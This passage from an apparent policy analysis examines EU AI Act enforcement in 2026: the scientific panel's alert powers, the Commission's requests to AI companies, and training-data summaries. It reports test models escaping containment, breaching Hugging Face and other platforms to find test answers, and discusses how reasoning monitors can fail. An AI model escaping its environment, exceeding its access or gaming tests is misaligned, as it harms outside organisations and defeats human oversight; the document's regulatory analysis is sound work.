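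The Advisory Forum, the body for industry and civil society, was late too. That spring, The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that 35 organisations and researchers had asked the AI Office when it would set up the forum, seven months after applications had closed. Slow recruitment seems a likelier explanation for the panel's delay than a special reluctance to appoint scientists who might issue alerts.

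### What an alert obliges the AI Office to do

Under Article 90, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. This low threshold lets the panel warn on evidence that would be much too thin to justify an order to a provider, and the AI Office then has to gather the remaining evidence.

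Members may start preparing an alert "at any time" without asking the Commission. Issuing it takes a simple majority of the panel's members, which most naturally means 31 of 60. On that reading, a member who is away or steps aside because of a conflict of interest has the same effect as a vote against. If ten members step aside, supporters need 31 of the remaining 50, or 62 percent. The panel can make a majority easier to reach through its rules of procedure, which must cover votes where members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing.

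*Article 90* requires the alert to name a contact at the provider and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel adds any other information it considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself. It sends alerts through a secure interface, where it can also correct or withdraw them.

Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter after informing the AI Board, but it is not obliged to. The official summary in the European Commission's *Article 90* likewise states that the Commission "can then assess the matter".

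The implementing regulation adds a modest duty. The AI Office "shall" evaluate each alert and decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or issue an order to the provider. It has two weeks from the day it receives a complete alert. If it decides against all three measures, it must close the alert. The office therefore can't lawfully ignore an alert, but it can disagree with one and close it the same day.

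The regulation doesn't require the Commission to explain a decision not to act. This is odd, because the same regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses to request information for the panel or turns down a national authority's request for the panel's help.

| | Request for information from a provider | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A rapporteur whom the Commission has appointed | Any members |
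| Support needed | One third of members (20 of 60) | Simple majority of members (31 of 60) |
| AI Office's deadline | Two weeks from a complete request | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Reasons if the office refuses | Required | No stated duty |
| What the AI Board hears | Regular reports on requests and decisions | Notice before a measure; no stated duty if the office closes the alert |

The two-week deadline is also less strict than it looks. At any time before deciding, the AI Office can ask the panel for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The regulation doesn't limit how often the office may ask.

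The three measures that the AI Office must consider within two weeks don't include designating a model as posing systemic risk. After an alert on the second ground, the Office could therefore meet the deadline by writing to the provider and leave the classification open for months.

Outsiders may never hear about an alert. The list of what the secretariat must publish includes the panel's opinions and recommendations but doesn't mention alerts. Even if an alert could be considered a kind of opinion, the secretariat doesn't have to publish business secrets, which an alert about a weakness in a named company's model will often contain.

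The panel has no right of appeal if the AI Office closes an alert or misses the deadline. A member could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, but the Ombudsman can't order the Commission to evaluate a model.

### What the panel can find out

Without the Commission's help, panel members have roughly the same access to information as any well-connected researcher. They can read the safety reports that companies publish, pay for ordinary access to models, and download open-weight models to test thoroughly. Insiders can contact them. Some members test unreleased models in their day jobs, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements that stop them from using the results in an alert.

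The panel can also hold hearings. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise one with companies or other stakeholders. Attendance is voluntary, but the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so people would notice if a company stayed away from a hearing on its own tests. This is a useful power for a panel with so few formal ones, and it needs far fewer supporters than an alert.

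The panel has to go through the AI Office to get a provider's internal documents. A rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a task, asks the office to have the Commission issue a request for information. The rapporteur must show that the panel can't do the task without the documents and that it isn't asking for more than it needs. The office weighs the panel's need against the provider's interest in keeping its secrets.

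The Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for each task, after consulting the chair. Panel members can begin an alert on their own initiative, but they can't ask for a provider's documents until the Commission has appointed one of them as rapporteur. Nothing suggests that the Commission has refused to do this, but withholding an appointment would be the least conspicuous way for it to slow down an unwelcome alert.

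Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time. On a full panel, the other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without seeing its most important evidence. They would rely on three colleagues much as the AI Office relies on providers, though unlike providers, the colleagues have no product to sell.

Own-initiative work is also unpaid. The Commission covers members' travel, but it pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A member can expect a fee for a month spent advising the office on how to measure training computation, but not for a month spent preparing an alert the office didn't ask for. The regulation doesn't provide a research budget either. University professors may be able to work without pay, but it will be harder for someone at a small non-profit who has to account for every hour to funders.

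### One alert from suspicion to decision

Suppose a company releases a model and reports that, in its tests, the model gave no meaningful help to anyone trying to grow a dangerous virus. A biologist on the panel doubts this and spends her evenings testing the model for two weeks. It corrects her mistakes in a laboratory procedure that it should have refused to discuss. Her investigation could end there if she has a grant application due, or if the company's software suspends her account for asking such questions.

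She wants to know how the company ran its tests. To find out, she needs the Commission to appoint her as rapporteur, but it might prefer the panel to concentrate on something else. If the Commission agrees, she needs the support of 20 members, which takes a week to collect. The AI Office then has two weeks to consider her request and could refuse it as too broad. It approves, and the company gets three weeks to reply. The company's documents show that the testers spent four hours on each task and never tried to get around the model's refusals.

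She drafts the alert, and the panel takes two weeks to discuss it and vote. Some members want stronger evidence before accusing a company. Others work in law or robotics and don't feel able to judge a question about virology. If only 28 members vote for the alert, the panel can't issue it, even if nobody votes against.

If she gets 31 votes, the AI Office may ask how much more the model helps than a textbook does. That is a fair question, but a proper answer could require a months-long experiment with volunteers, and the two weeks for a decision don't begin until she replies. She may reply that she doesn't know and that the Commission should find out.

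The AI Office can then close the alert, send the company another list of questions, or evaluate the model after informing the AI Board. Sending questions would count as a measure and might be the easiest way to appear active. If the Office launches any measure, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on it, so the biologist may get to help choose the tests. But if the Commission hires her to run the evaluation, it may have to take her off that advisory task to protect her impartiality.

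These periods add up to twelve weeks from the first suspicion to the first decision, if nothing stalls. Any testing or order to the company would come later. She could have cut the twelve weeks to six by skipping the request for documents. That would often be the better choice, since the law requires only a reason to suspect, and the Commission can obtain the documents itself.

The model in this example is already on sale. If she had learned of the same weakness in a model still in the company's laboratory, the alert could also fail because it is unsettled how far the Act covers models in testing, a question Euronews raised in October.

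She could also phone the AI Office. The office doesn't need an alert to use any of its powers, so an official who found her convincing could start drafting questions the next day. The formal procedure is most useful when the officials or their superiors aren't convinced.

### What the panel has done so far

The panel held its first regular meeting online some time after the June appointments. On 9 October it met again for a special session with Virkkunen. They discussed the incidents in which models had escaped control, how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build better AI systems.

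dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the same day that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has contributed questions to the requests since the special session. The first letters had apparently gone out by then, so the panel's questions probably went into a later round. In his newsletter of 24 November, Uuk cites a report that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information.

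The Commission asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to explain whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Any competent regulator would have asked these questions without scientific advice. Uuk also mentions a more specialised question about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed the same subject on 9 October. This overlap is the best public hint that its members changed what the Commission asked, though the AI Office may have put the subject on the panel's agenda because it already intended to ask.

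The Commission's account doesn't mention a rapporteur or a vote by a third of the members, so the panel probably passed on its questions informally. This is quicker than making a formal request, but after a formal request the rapporteur and contributors can be given access to the provider's reply. Members who only suggest a question have no such right, and will learn what the AI Office chooses to tell them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. If no panel member sees them, the experts who proposed a question can't point out that a company has avoided it.

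The panel first met in person on 23 November, in Brussels, with some members online. In the morning, the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects it wanted scientific advice on, and invited members to propose other subjects. The afternoon discussion covered the scope of the panel's initial work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

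Apart from evaluations, these areas closely match the AI Office's contracts for outside technical help. The overlap could waste effort, but it could also be useful, because panel members could check whether a contractor's test is hard enough before the office relies on it. The members were still settling the scope of this work when almost a quarter of their two-year term had passed.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has also been introducing the panel to the Act's other bodies. He and Moës spoke to the Advisory Forum on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, and he spoke to the AI Board two days later. The Board is the more valuable contact because the AI Office must report to it on the panel's requests for information, so the national governments on it could ask why the office had refused one. A chair they already know will find it easier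 to interest them.

The panel has probably not issued any qualified alerts. None of the Commission's accounts of these meetings mentions one, nor does the panel's own page, which the Commission updated in November. The AI Office would have had to inform the Board before acting on an alert, and the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions a discussion of incidents but no alert. The panel could still have issued one that the AI Office closed, since nobody would have had to announce it.

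### Leverage and dependence

People who think the panel has real leverage can point out that the Commission has tied its own reputation to it. Virkkunen has cited the experts' guidance to reassure the public. If 31 of them warned about a particular model and the AI Office closed the alert without explanation, she would be under heavy pressure to justify that decision if the public found out. Members can be dismissed for disclosing confidential information, but they can still discuss a danger that they can demonstrate with public information.

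An alert could also help the AI Office, so the panel's best allies may be officials there. A well-argued alert would give the office weeks of free work by people it could never afford to hire. A company that challenged an evaluation in court would find it harder to call the measure arbitrary if a majority of an independent panel had asked for it. Officials who wanted to act could also show the alert to cautious superiors.

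The majority rule also gives an alert more weight. If only about 25 members work mainly on frontier risk, they could support a request for information by themselves, but to issue an alert they would have to persuade at least six colleagues from other fields. This partly answers the worry that the law gives one school of thought direct access to the regulator, but it also means that an urgent warning could fail because too few members understood it.

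The argument that the panel has little leverage is that the Commission controls almost everything it needs. The Commission chose the members and will decide in 2028 whether to renew their terms. It appoints the rapporteurs and pays them only for work that the AI Office requests. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the secretariat, which must propose and agree to the panel's rules of procedure before the panel can adopt them. The AI Office also decides whether the panel sees a company's documents and whether to act on the panel's alerts.

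Much of this is usually harmless. An advisory body needs someone to book rooms and pay fees, and the AI Office has good reasons to want the panel's advice. The arrangement will become difficult when the panel wants something the Commission doesn't. For example, its members might want to warn about a danger the AI Office missed in a provider's report, or about a European company's model that the Commission has been promoting.

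Nothing of this kind happened in the panel's first six months. The Commission already wanted answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, the incidents were in the newspapers, and the scientists helped it ask. This was a real contribution, and may be the most effective kind for experts who want to influence what a regulator asks. But it shows little about whether the panel could make a reluctant Commission act. Under current law, the panel could make the Commission look at the problem, but would then have to rely on argument and embarrassment to get it to act.

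### What a first alert would reveal

The best test of the panel's influence would be an alert about a danger that the Commission had shown no sign of pursuing. If the alert led the AI Office to evaluate the model, and the evaluation confirmed what the panel suspected, that would show that the procedure works. An alert about an incident that was already widely discussed would be weaker evidence, since the Commission would probably have acted anyway.

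How the AI Office closes an alert could be just as revealing. If it explained that it had tested the panel's claim and found it wrong, the experts would have kept their influence even though their claim was rejected. If it closed a well-supported alert without comment, and the model later caused the harm the panel had described, it would be very hard to argue that allowing the Commission to act on alerts, without requiring it to, was enough.

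Outsiders can judge these cases only if they know about them. The AI Office could publish how many alerts and requests for information it receives from the panel each year, how many it acts on and how long it takes, without naming any company. The Commission could also oblige the office to give the panel reasons when it closes an alert. This would require amending the Commission's own implementing regulation, with the member states' approval, but not the AI Act.

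## What the first enforcement actions show

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the European Commission wrote to more than 30 AI companies with questions about safety, security or copyright. It sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. By early December 2026 nobody had reported that the Commission had formally evaluated a model, ordered a company to change one or fined anyone. It was considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, but lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the break-ins.

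### Two escapes in July

In mid-July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment meant to contain them. Casovan explains in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the models worked out that the answers to their test were on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They got out of the test environment and into the platform's live systems, which nobody had asked them to do.

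Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. It disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. They also breached four other platforms, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026).

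The incident later turned out to be larger. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that more than 700 agents, or working copies of the models, had escaped OpenAI's controls. On 1 October, more than five weeks after the Commission wrote its first letters, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents may have accessed. Many of them may have suffered no harm.

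Anthropic then went through 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation. The models should have been isolated, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic stopped all such tests on 23 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

Escapes occurred in three of the 141,006 tests, or about one in 47,000, so an inspector who reran 500 of them would have had about a 1 percent chance of seeing an escape. Checking whether the test environment was cut off from the internet might have revealed the fault in an afternoon. A small regulator could do that, provided it knew to look at the test environment as well as the results.

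### How the Commission learned of them

On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both privately informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The official said the companies were still sending information and the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up formally.

This seems to contradict Brando Benifei, the MEP who said that "we" had learned of the OpenAI incident from a corporate blog, but both statements could be true. The official was speaking for the Commission, while Benifei sits in the Parliament, which doesn't receive providers' confidential reports. The official didn't say how much notice the companies had given. A phone call the evening before OpenAI's announcement would fit that account, although Hugging Face had by then disclosed the intrusion without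 knowing its source.

The law may not have obliged either company to report. The duty applies only to serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law. Copying datasets and credentials doesn't easily fit any of these categories, unless they contained personal data or the copying caused serious damage.

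Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, disagrees. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in Europe, so the alliance thinks OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents.

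The alliance also points out that almost everything known about the breach comes from OpenAI, the company that caused it. The main exception is what Hugging Face detected itself. If the models had entered a system with less watchful owners, the Commission would have depended on OpenAI to notice the escape and judge it serious enough to report. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had already failed to submit a required report on an incident in May.

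Members of the scientific panel raised the same problem at a meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, warning her that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Faisal writes that Virkkunen cited more than 20 documented cases in 2026 of frontier models escaping control. The Commission hasn't published how many incident reports it received, so outsiders can't tell how many of those cases the companies reported.

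### The letters of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information 22 days after gaining the power to do so. Virkkunen confirmed the requests two days later in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models.

In its safety questions, the Commission asked how companies protected their models and buildings, in particular how they would prevent a person or another AI from stealing a model. It asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' recommendations. It also asked how they monitored the use of a model after release.

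These are sensible subjects, and two of them go beyond paperwork. A company can truthfully say it hired an outside evaluator even if it gave them only a week and ignored the results. Asking about access and follow-up makes this harder to hide. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, the safeguard that had failed in July.

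More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv, the Commission wrote to developers that hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright or hadn't published the required summary of their training data. The summary requirement had applied to new models for a year by then.

Press reports differ slightly about who received which questions. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Her article, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gives no separate figure for copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The most likely explanation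 is that a large group received basic questions and a smaller one also had to answer the safety questions.

Some leading laboratories received no safety questions in August. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in the preceding months. This is a reasonable way for a small office to save time, and it rewards companies for talking. But the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request, and it can't do so for an evasive answer in a friendly meeting. It may therefore find it hardest to hold the companies it knows best to their answers.

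It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies left out. Both had been in talks with the Commission since July, which would fit Virkkunen's explanation. But in October she named both companies and mentioned several Chinese firms, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) presents those remarks as finally identifying some of the original recipients.

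### Why a "simple" request matters

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The term comes from EU competition law, under which the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or compel it to answer by adopting a decision. In competition cases, the Commission can't fine a company for ignoring a simple request, but it can fine one for giving a false answer.

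Under the procedure Euractiv describes, the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. This is closer to the procedure in competition law than to the text of the AI Act, which seems stricter because it allows a fine for failing to comply with a request.

A cautious regulator has good reasons to begin with a simple letter. It is quick to prepare and gives the company little to challenge in court, and most large companies will answer it. When one doesn't, the regulator loses some weeks. The letters are also weak evidence of the Commission's readiness for a confrontation, because it could send them without deciding that any company had done something wrong.

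### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the July incidents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews. Faisal dates these requests to 14 October, but on 9 October Virkkunen had already spoken about requests to both companies. On the 14th, she announced in a speech in Dublin that enforcement had begun.

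With input from panel members, the European Commission later asked both companies to list every containment breach. A complete list matters because a published account usually covers only the incident that someone outside the company noticed. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations show how much such an account can leave out.

The AI Office can only partly check such a list. It can compare the list with incident reports, whistleblowers' messages and victims' accounts, and it can ask for the logs. But even an honest company will leave out a breach it never detected, and these checks may not catch the omission if the breach left no trace outside the company.

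Uuk reports that the Commission asked about models becoming harder to monitor, which partly addresses this. Companies often look for misbehaviour by having software read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. This method fails if the model stops writing down what matters, or if there is too much text for anyone to act on.

Küsters thinks the second problem is already serious. Based on the technical details OpenAI presented in early August, he argues that many copies of the models had shared methods, so the usual picture of a single rogue agent is wrong. A monitor may recognise misbehaviour when researchers show it one suspicious run, but raising a useful alarm in time is much harder when there are millions of runs and most alarms are false.

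Frontier-risk experts can use this to improve the Commission's questions. A company asked whether it monitors its agents will answer yes. Officials can find out whether the monitoring worked by asking how many alerts the system raised during the July test, how many of those a person read and how long it took someone to stop the agents. The Commission hasn't published its exact wording, so we can't tell which kind of question it asked.

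### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers began asking whether the law needed updating, because it doesn't make clear what happens when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

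Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting a model into service. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI didn't intend to run a trial on Hugging Face.

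The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official told Euronews anonymously that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why people outside the laboratory deserve protection, but the exemption depends on what the company was doing, not on the harm. The official's version also means that, if the Act doesn't apply during testing, OpenAI had no duty under it to contain the models until they had already escaped. The Commission could then criticise how the company reported the escape and limited the damage, but it would struggle to punish the poor containment that caused the escape.

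To do that, the Commission needs to rely on the broader position it gave Soares, that a provider's duties last from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. The text gives this position some support. Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from a model's development, and the word "development" would have little effect if the duties began only on the day of release. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training ends, which further supports the position.

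The Code of Practice likewise covers a model's whole life, and both companies signed it. But a voluntary code can't widen the Act's scope. If a court decided that the Act doesn't reach testing, the companies' promises about testing would still be useful for judging their good faith, but the Commission couldn't fine them just for breaking those promises.

The dispute may depend on which model caused the damage and whether it was already on the market. Article 2(8) covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it is a weak defence for tests of a model already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, the same month as the breach, so a gap of a few days could decide this part of the case. DW reported around the 21st that the launch had taken place earlier that month. If Europeans could already use GPT-5.6 Sol when the test began, OpenAI would have to argue that the version under test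 was different, or that the other, unreleased model caused the damage.

Anthropic's three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal test model, and Faisal describes only the test model as unreleased. Neither company can rely on the extra time that the Act gives to models released before August 2025.

| The model when it escaped | If the exemption covers all testing before release | If duties begin with training |
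|---|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| Unreleased, but later sold in the EU | No duty to contain it during the test | Poor containment can be a breach |
| Never sold in the EU | No duties | Doubtful, because the company may never become its provider |

The last row is a problem for the Commission on either reading. Under the Act, a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, so a company that tests a dangerous model and then abandons it may never become its provider. The Commission could still argue that the company neglected risks connected with its other, released models, for example if it used the same faulty test environment for all of them.

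### Models used inside a company

A related gap concerns models that a company uses internally before releasing them, or never releases. A laboratory might let its newest model write code and run experiments for months, with access to computers and networks that the public never gets. An escape during that work could be at least as serious as one during a short test.

Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Frontier models are the most likely to fall into that class, so the preamble supports the Commission's position here.

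But a recital only helps judges interpret the articles, and can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. An American company using an unreleased model on American servers could argue that it hasn't put that model on the EU market. If it later sold the model in Europe, the Commission could demand its records from the period of internal use. Those records might be enough to investigate an accident afterwards, but they wouldn't let the AI Office check the safeguards during internal use, when the safeguards would matter most.

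An amendment could settle both questions, for instance by extending Article 55 to any model above the training threshold that a company with EU customers develops or uses. This would require companies to share more about unreleased models with the Commission, and some would oppose it for that reason. Without an amendment, the Commission has to test its interpretation in a real case and wait for the Court to rule.

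### Letters and launches

The AI Office acted quickly, sending its first letters five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, during the Brussels summer holidays. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny. It didn't need an AI law to do this, but it acted seven weeks after the AI Office's first letters.

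The next step, opening formal proceedings, took much longer. On 4 December, 102 days after the first letters, Bloomberg reported that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic might open that month or in January. Stanciuc relays that report and a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

OpenAI was releasing models faster than the Commission was acting. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and, after the breach, stopped work on its advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks. By November it was selling a version of Astra. OpenAI had investigated the breach, tightened its security and released a new generation of models before the Commission decided whether to open a case about the old one.

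A formal case, with its right of reply and a possible appeal, will add months to this. If the case concerns only the weaknesses of GPT-5.6, hardly anyone will be using the model by the time the case ends. The Commission seems aware of this problem, since most of its known questions are about how the companies contain, test and monitor their models in general. Those practices carry over from one model to the next, so an order to improve them could still be useful in 2028.

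The comparison has limits, because a regulator can affect the second of two launches without finishing a case between them. A company that expects questions may prepare better answers. But OpenAI's two-week pause began before the first formal letters went out, so the breach itself and the publicity seem more likely causes.

### What four months can show

The letters alone are weak evidence for any side of the debate, because almost everyone would have predicted them. Supporters of the existing law expected companies to answer questions. Critics who think the AI Office is too small still believed that its 40 people could write to 30 companies, and those who suspect the Commission is timid expected it to start with something mild.

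OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to the Commission before it could fine them, and both replied after it gained that power. This supports Virkkunen's view that large companies will cooperate with a small office. But the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents inadequate, and more than 30 companies had either published no proper training summary or left informal questions unanswered. Formal powers were more effective than goodwill, at least at getting replies, though the quality of those replies is still unknown.

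Critics of the office's capacity can point out that it learned of both incidents from the companies, has relied on them for most of the details since, and has reported no evaluation in four months. But a regulator with 200 staff might also have wanted written answers before testing anything, and might have waited because of the dispute over Article 2(8). The delay would count more heavily against the office if it still hadn't tested anything by the spring, long after receiving the answers.

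The limited evidence so far mostly goes against the fear that enforcement will keep new models out of Europe. The only launch known to have been delayed that summer was GPT-5.6, and DW reports that OpenAI held it back at the request of the US government. No company has publicly blamed the August letters for a late release. A questionnaire is a light burden, though, and this could change if the Commission starts demanding access to models before or soon after launch.

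In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) suggested that outsiders should watch whether the Commission named the companies it had written to and whether it moved on to evaluations. The Commission has since named two of those companies.

### From letters to a case

If the Commission opens proceedings, the duty it cites will matter more than the announcement. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that ground would confront the companies directly with the dispute over pre-release testing, and would probably bring it before the Court. A case about a late report or an incomplete answer would be easier to win but would leave that dispute unresolved.

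The timing of the incidents creates a second legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission can't fine them for incidents that happened before its power to fine began on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after that date, for instance if a company kept using inadequate containment or monitoring.

It would be more telling if the AI Office checked one of the replies itself. Suppose OpenAI has answered that its monitoring now catches an escaping agent within minutes. The office could use its evaluation powers to test this on a model now on sale in the EU, with outside experts and access to the company's infrastructure. The exemption for testing before release wouldn't apply, because the model would already be on the market. The office would need specialists who could design the test, and superiors willing to insist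 on access if OpenAI objected.

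## Whether providers comply before anyone is fined

For almost a year, most large AI companies neglected their duty to publish a summary of each model's training data, which is the duty outsiders can check most easily. They began publishing the summaries as 2 August 2026 approached, although the Commission still hasn't fined anyone. The prospect of a fine therefore seems to have been enough to make companies produce documents. There is much less evidence that the law has changed how they test their models or decide to release them, partly because the documents that would show it are confidential.

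### What the safety chapter requires

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four broad duties in Article 55 into ten commitments. It builds them around a safety framework, the document in which a company explains how it manages systemic risk. The company must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria, with a safety margin.

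The company must assess each model fully before releasing it and give the AI Office a model report by the release date. In the report, the company justifies its decision to release the model and gives all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 working days later.

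Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is about as safe as one already assessed, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* explains that the requirement targets models riskier than those already on the EU market.

Under the Code, a company has between two and 15 days after a serious incident to send a first report, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, and the Code expressly includes cyberattacks. That inclusion matters for the July escapes because lawyers doubt that the break-ins count as serious incidents under the AI Act itself. The Commission says OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, informed it before they informed the public, but it does not say whether either company sent the report the Code describes.

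The company must also make particular people responsible for risk. For example, a board committee can oversee the work, one executive can manage the risks, and another, who doesn't run research or products, can monitor them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, offers a checklist for this.

Very little of this has to be public. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders who study compliance therefore rely mostly on what companies chose to publish.

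### Who signed

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small developers whose models are far from the systemic-risk class, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. The list was longer a year earlier, but no leading developer has left it.

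xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign anything, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list of signatories either.

Refusing to sign the Code is legal and doesn't change a provider's binding duties. But Meta, which did not sign, can't cite the Code when it has to show the AI Office that it meets those duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

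### The missing training summaries

Every provider must publish a training summary using the AI Office's template, whether or not it signed the Code. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, so it is a good test of whether providers comply with the law before anyone can enforce it.

The duty to publish a summary of training data had little effect at first. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only brief descriptions of the training data, much as they had for earlier models.

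Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched the web, model repositories and companies' legal pages in January 2026. They found five public summaries of training content, counting a Microsoft document titled "Data Summary" that didn't say it was meant to fulfil the duty to publish one. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five on 242 points drawn from the template. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, got 93 percent for transparency, and Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33 percent.

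Google and OpenAI said that winter that they were still working out what the law required. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that they were exploiting the year without enforcement. The later counts fit that explanation better than the companies' own.

| Date | Summaries found | Models without one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
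| January 2026 | 5 | – | Blankvoort and colleagues |
| About July 2026 | 11 models covered | – | Maynard |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | AI Accountability Lab |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | AI Accountability Lab |

The July figure comes from Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries and found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. All three had published theirs by 7 August or soon afterwards. The counts used different methods, so the exact increases mean little, but better searching is unlikely to explain a rise from 11 to 39 within weeks of the deadline.

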